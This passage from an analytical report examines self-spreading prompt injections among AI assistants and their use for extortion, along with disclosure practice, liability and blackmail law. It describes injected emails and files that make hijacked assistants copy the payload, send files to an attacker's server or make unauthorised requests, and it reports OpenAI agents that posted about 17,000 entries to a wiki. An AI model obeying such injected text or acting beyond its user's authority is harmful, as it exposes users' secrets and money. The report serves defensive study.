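| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% |

In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three infected files, early infections had an *R* of 1.3 to 2.1. Most infected assistants infected no others, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the spread. One file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections in its run. An assistant whose memory had been cleared could be reinfected by a file still in use.

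Between 96% and 100% of infected assistants sent files to the attacker's server, which may be the most worrying result for extortion because a blackmailer could search those files for secrets. But the test depended on OpenClaw's default settings, which let an assistant contact almost any public website and save memories without screening them. All the assistants in a given simulation also used the same model. A list of approved websites would have blocked the attacker's server, so the models would have had to copy the payload themselves to spread it.

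Better models also made the attack more expensive to develop. The search for a payload that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 test jobs. The researchers stopped a search against Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, so they do not know whether a search with a larger budget would have succeeded. A more expensive search raises the one-off cost in the expected-return formula, but an attacker can recover that cost more easily if the payload spreads widely.

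Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL studied "mind viruses", ideas that spread between AI agents through files the agents load repeatedly. A one-paragraph warning cut the spread to nearly zero, according to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026). An attacker who knew the warning might find a way around it.

Agents can also judge other agents' requests poorly. In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026), one agent asked another to do something its user had not authorised. Reminding the second agent of an earlier, limited promise to help raised the share of unauthorised requests it made from 43.3% to 96.7%. A follow-up, *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026), examined how to repair reports that had relied on a false claim. Agents corrected 16 of 63 reports after an ordinary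 correction, and 36 of 63 when the correction named the reports that depended on the claim. Software outside the agents blocked every unapproved request. Both studies used a small model, Qwen3-4B, and a stronger one might do much better. Still, the reports left uncorrected show why withdrawing the original infected file may not be enough.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had found self-copying injections while training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) describes the simplest example, in which a user asks an assistant to answer an email and arrange a training session. Hidden text in the email causes the assistant to quote the whole message in its reply, which sends the hidden text on to the recipient. Other versions spread through files and Slack messages.

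OpenAI had given the attacking model the explicit goal of making an injection repeat itself, so these examples are not evidence that payloads generally start to copy themselves. The vulnerable models were GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. OpenAI now uses the same goal to train future models. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) also reports that OpenAI observed no effects outside simulated tool calls.

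*Share-Borne AI Virus* mentions 506 posts with injections within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. These posts show that people plant payloads where agents will read them, but the count is not evidence that any agent obeyed one and passed it on. There appears to be no confirmed case of a payload spreading by itself between real users' assistants.

A fast-spreading payload might suit theft better than blackmail. It would attract attention and probably a quick fix, while a blackmailer needs time to find a secret and negotiate with each victim. A slow payload that quietly copied files would be more useful to an extortionist, particularly if it spread between people who know each other, because the extortionist could then see whom each victim would want to keep a secret from.

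### What holds extortion back

Most mailboxes probably contain nothing the owner would pay thousands of dollars to protect. An attacker who sends payloads indiscriminately has to search many mailboxes to find a good target, while one who picks a target first has to get past that person's assistant. Language models make the search cheaper. If the cost per hijacked assistant in the earlier example fell from $15 to $1, extortion would earn $1,400 instead of breaking even, but that is still much less than theft would earn.

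The victim also has to believe that the attacker has the secret, will reveal it unless paid, and will keep quiet if paid. Quoting a private message proves only the first. Since the attacker can keep a copy and demand another payment later, a sensible victim may decide paying is pointless. The attacker would not solve this problem by writing a better payload or reaching more people.

Then the attacker has to receive the money without getting caught. Many people have never bought cryptocurrency, and a bank transfer leaves a trail. An assistant with a payment tool might make payment easier, but an attacker who can use that tool freely could just take the money.

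Approval requests, such as those in Wallet, reduce theft by stopping a hijacked assistant from paying by itself, but a frightened user could still approve a payment to a blackmailer. If products become much better at blocking unauthorised payments, persuading or threatening the person who can authorise them will become more attractive to attackers compared with theft. Ordinary fraud would also become more attractive, and unlike blackmail, it doesn't require knowing a victim's secret.

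The strongest competitor to these attacks is ordinary email extortion, in which a swindler falsely claims to have compromising webcam footage. This bluff does not depend on an assistant following injected instructions, and nobody has to search a mailbox. In the example, the blackmailer takes $2,000 before costs by emailing 100,000 people. A bluff sent to the same number would take as much if four of them paid $500 each. Prompt injection can be more profitable only if real secrets bring in far more money per victim, or if assistants follow the injected instructions much more often.

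Agents that know their users' finances could help a blackmailer set a demand the victim can afford, as an extortionist who used Claude Code did with stolen financial records. Longer memories would expose more secrets to a single attack, and cheap models could negotiate with victims. Better resistance to injection and tighter limits on outgoing data would reduce both theft and extortion.

### Disclosure and incident reporting

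Attackers can use a flaw until the provider fixes it, so how quickly it is reported and fixed affects how many people they can reach. Microsoft took about eight months to patch the Copilot Personal flaw, and the Grok attack still worked 11 weeks after Adversa AI reported it. Researchers have to decide how much to publish in the meantime. Adversa AI withheld its working payload, while Zhang and colleagues released a minimal implementation of AgentWorm so others could reproduce their results.

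Prompt injection is also hard to classify in the usual process for reporting flaws. A company can treat a successful attack as a security vulnerability or as bad model behavior, and OpenAI treated Rehberger's first report on ChatGPT's memory as the latter. The label matters less to users than whether somebody fixes the flaw and tells them about it.

Disclosing a flaw is different from reporting an incident, in which an AI system has done something wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Later that month, the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six cases from the previous six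 months.

The framework is voluntary and concerns models that behave in unexpected or worrying ways. It would not necessarily cover a criminal who hijacks a customer's assistant and blackmails the customer by email. EU and UK data protection law requires organisations to report many personal data breaches to a regulator, but a company can report only a breach it knows about. If assistants leak data through requests that look normal, the victim may learn of the breach before the company does.

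### Liability when a hijacked agent acts

Victims often cannot find the attacker and may instead seek compensation from the company behind the assistant. Courts have little experience with such claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That case involved no attacker, and a company whose assistant follows an attacker's instructions could argue that it took reasonable care.

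The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability for a defective product just because a third party exploited the defect. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses or breaches of privacy by themselves. Someone whose hijacked agent destroyed family photographs might therefore have a claim under it, but a blackmail victim might need to rely on other law to recover the money they paid.

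US rules that limit a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers may not cover payments made by a hijacked agent. The rules generally exclude transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave the means of payment, and a user who connects a bank account to an agent has arguably done that. But the user never authorised the attacker, and the agent isn't a person. The result may also depend on whether the user approved the payment and what information the approval request included.

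### How extortion law applies to the attacker

The law on blackmail is clearer, because it focuses on the demand and the intention behind it. In England and Wales, the Theft Act 1968 defines blackmail as an unwarranted demand with menaces, made to gain money or property or to cause someone else to lose it. A demand can be blackmail even if the victim does not pay, the threat is a bluff, or someone else would carry it out. An attacker who writes a threat into a payload for an assistant to deliver is using the assistant much as earlier blackmailers used the post.

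US federal law similarly bans interstate or international messages that threaten a person's property or reputation to extort something of value. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also covers extortion based on threats to reveal information taken from a computer without authorization.

An attacker who used a vaguer payload would be harder to prosecute for blackmail. If the attacker told an assistant only to get money from its user, and the model came up with the threat, prosecutors would have to show that the attacker intended a threat or at least meant the assistant to use one if necessary. They might find it easier to prove fraud or illegal access to data. The Theft Act's definition of blackmail would also not cover a demand unrelated to money or property, such as an order to withdraw from an election, although other offences might.

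The user of a hijacked assistant would normally lack the intent that blackmail requires. But if the assistant sent a threat to the user's colleague, it would come from the user's account, so the police might reasonably suspect the user first. A record of what the assistant read just before sending the threat could be the user's best defence.
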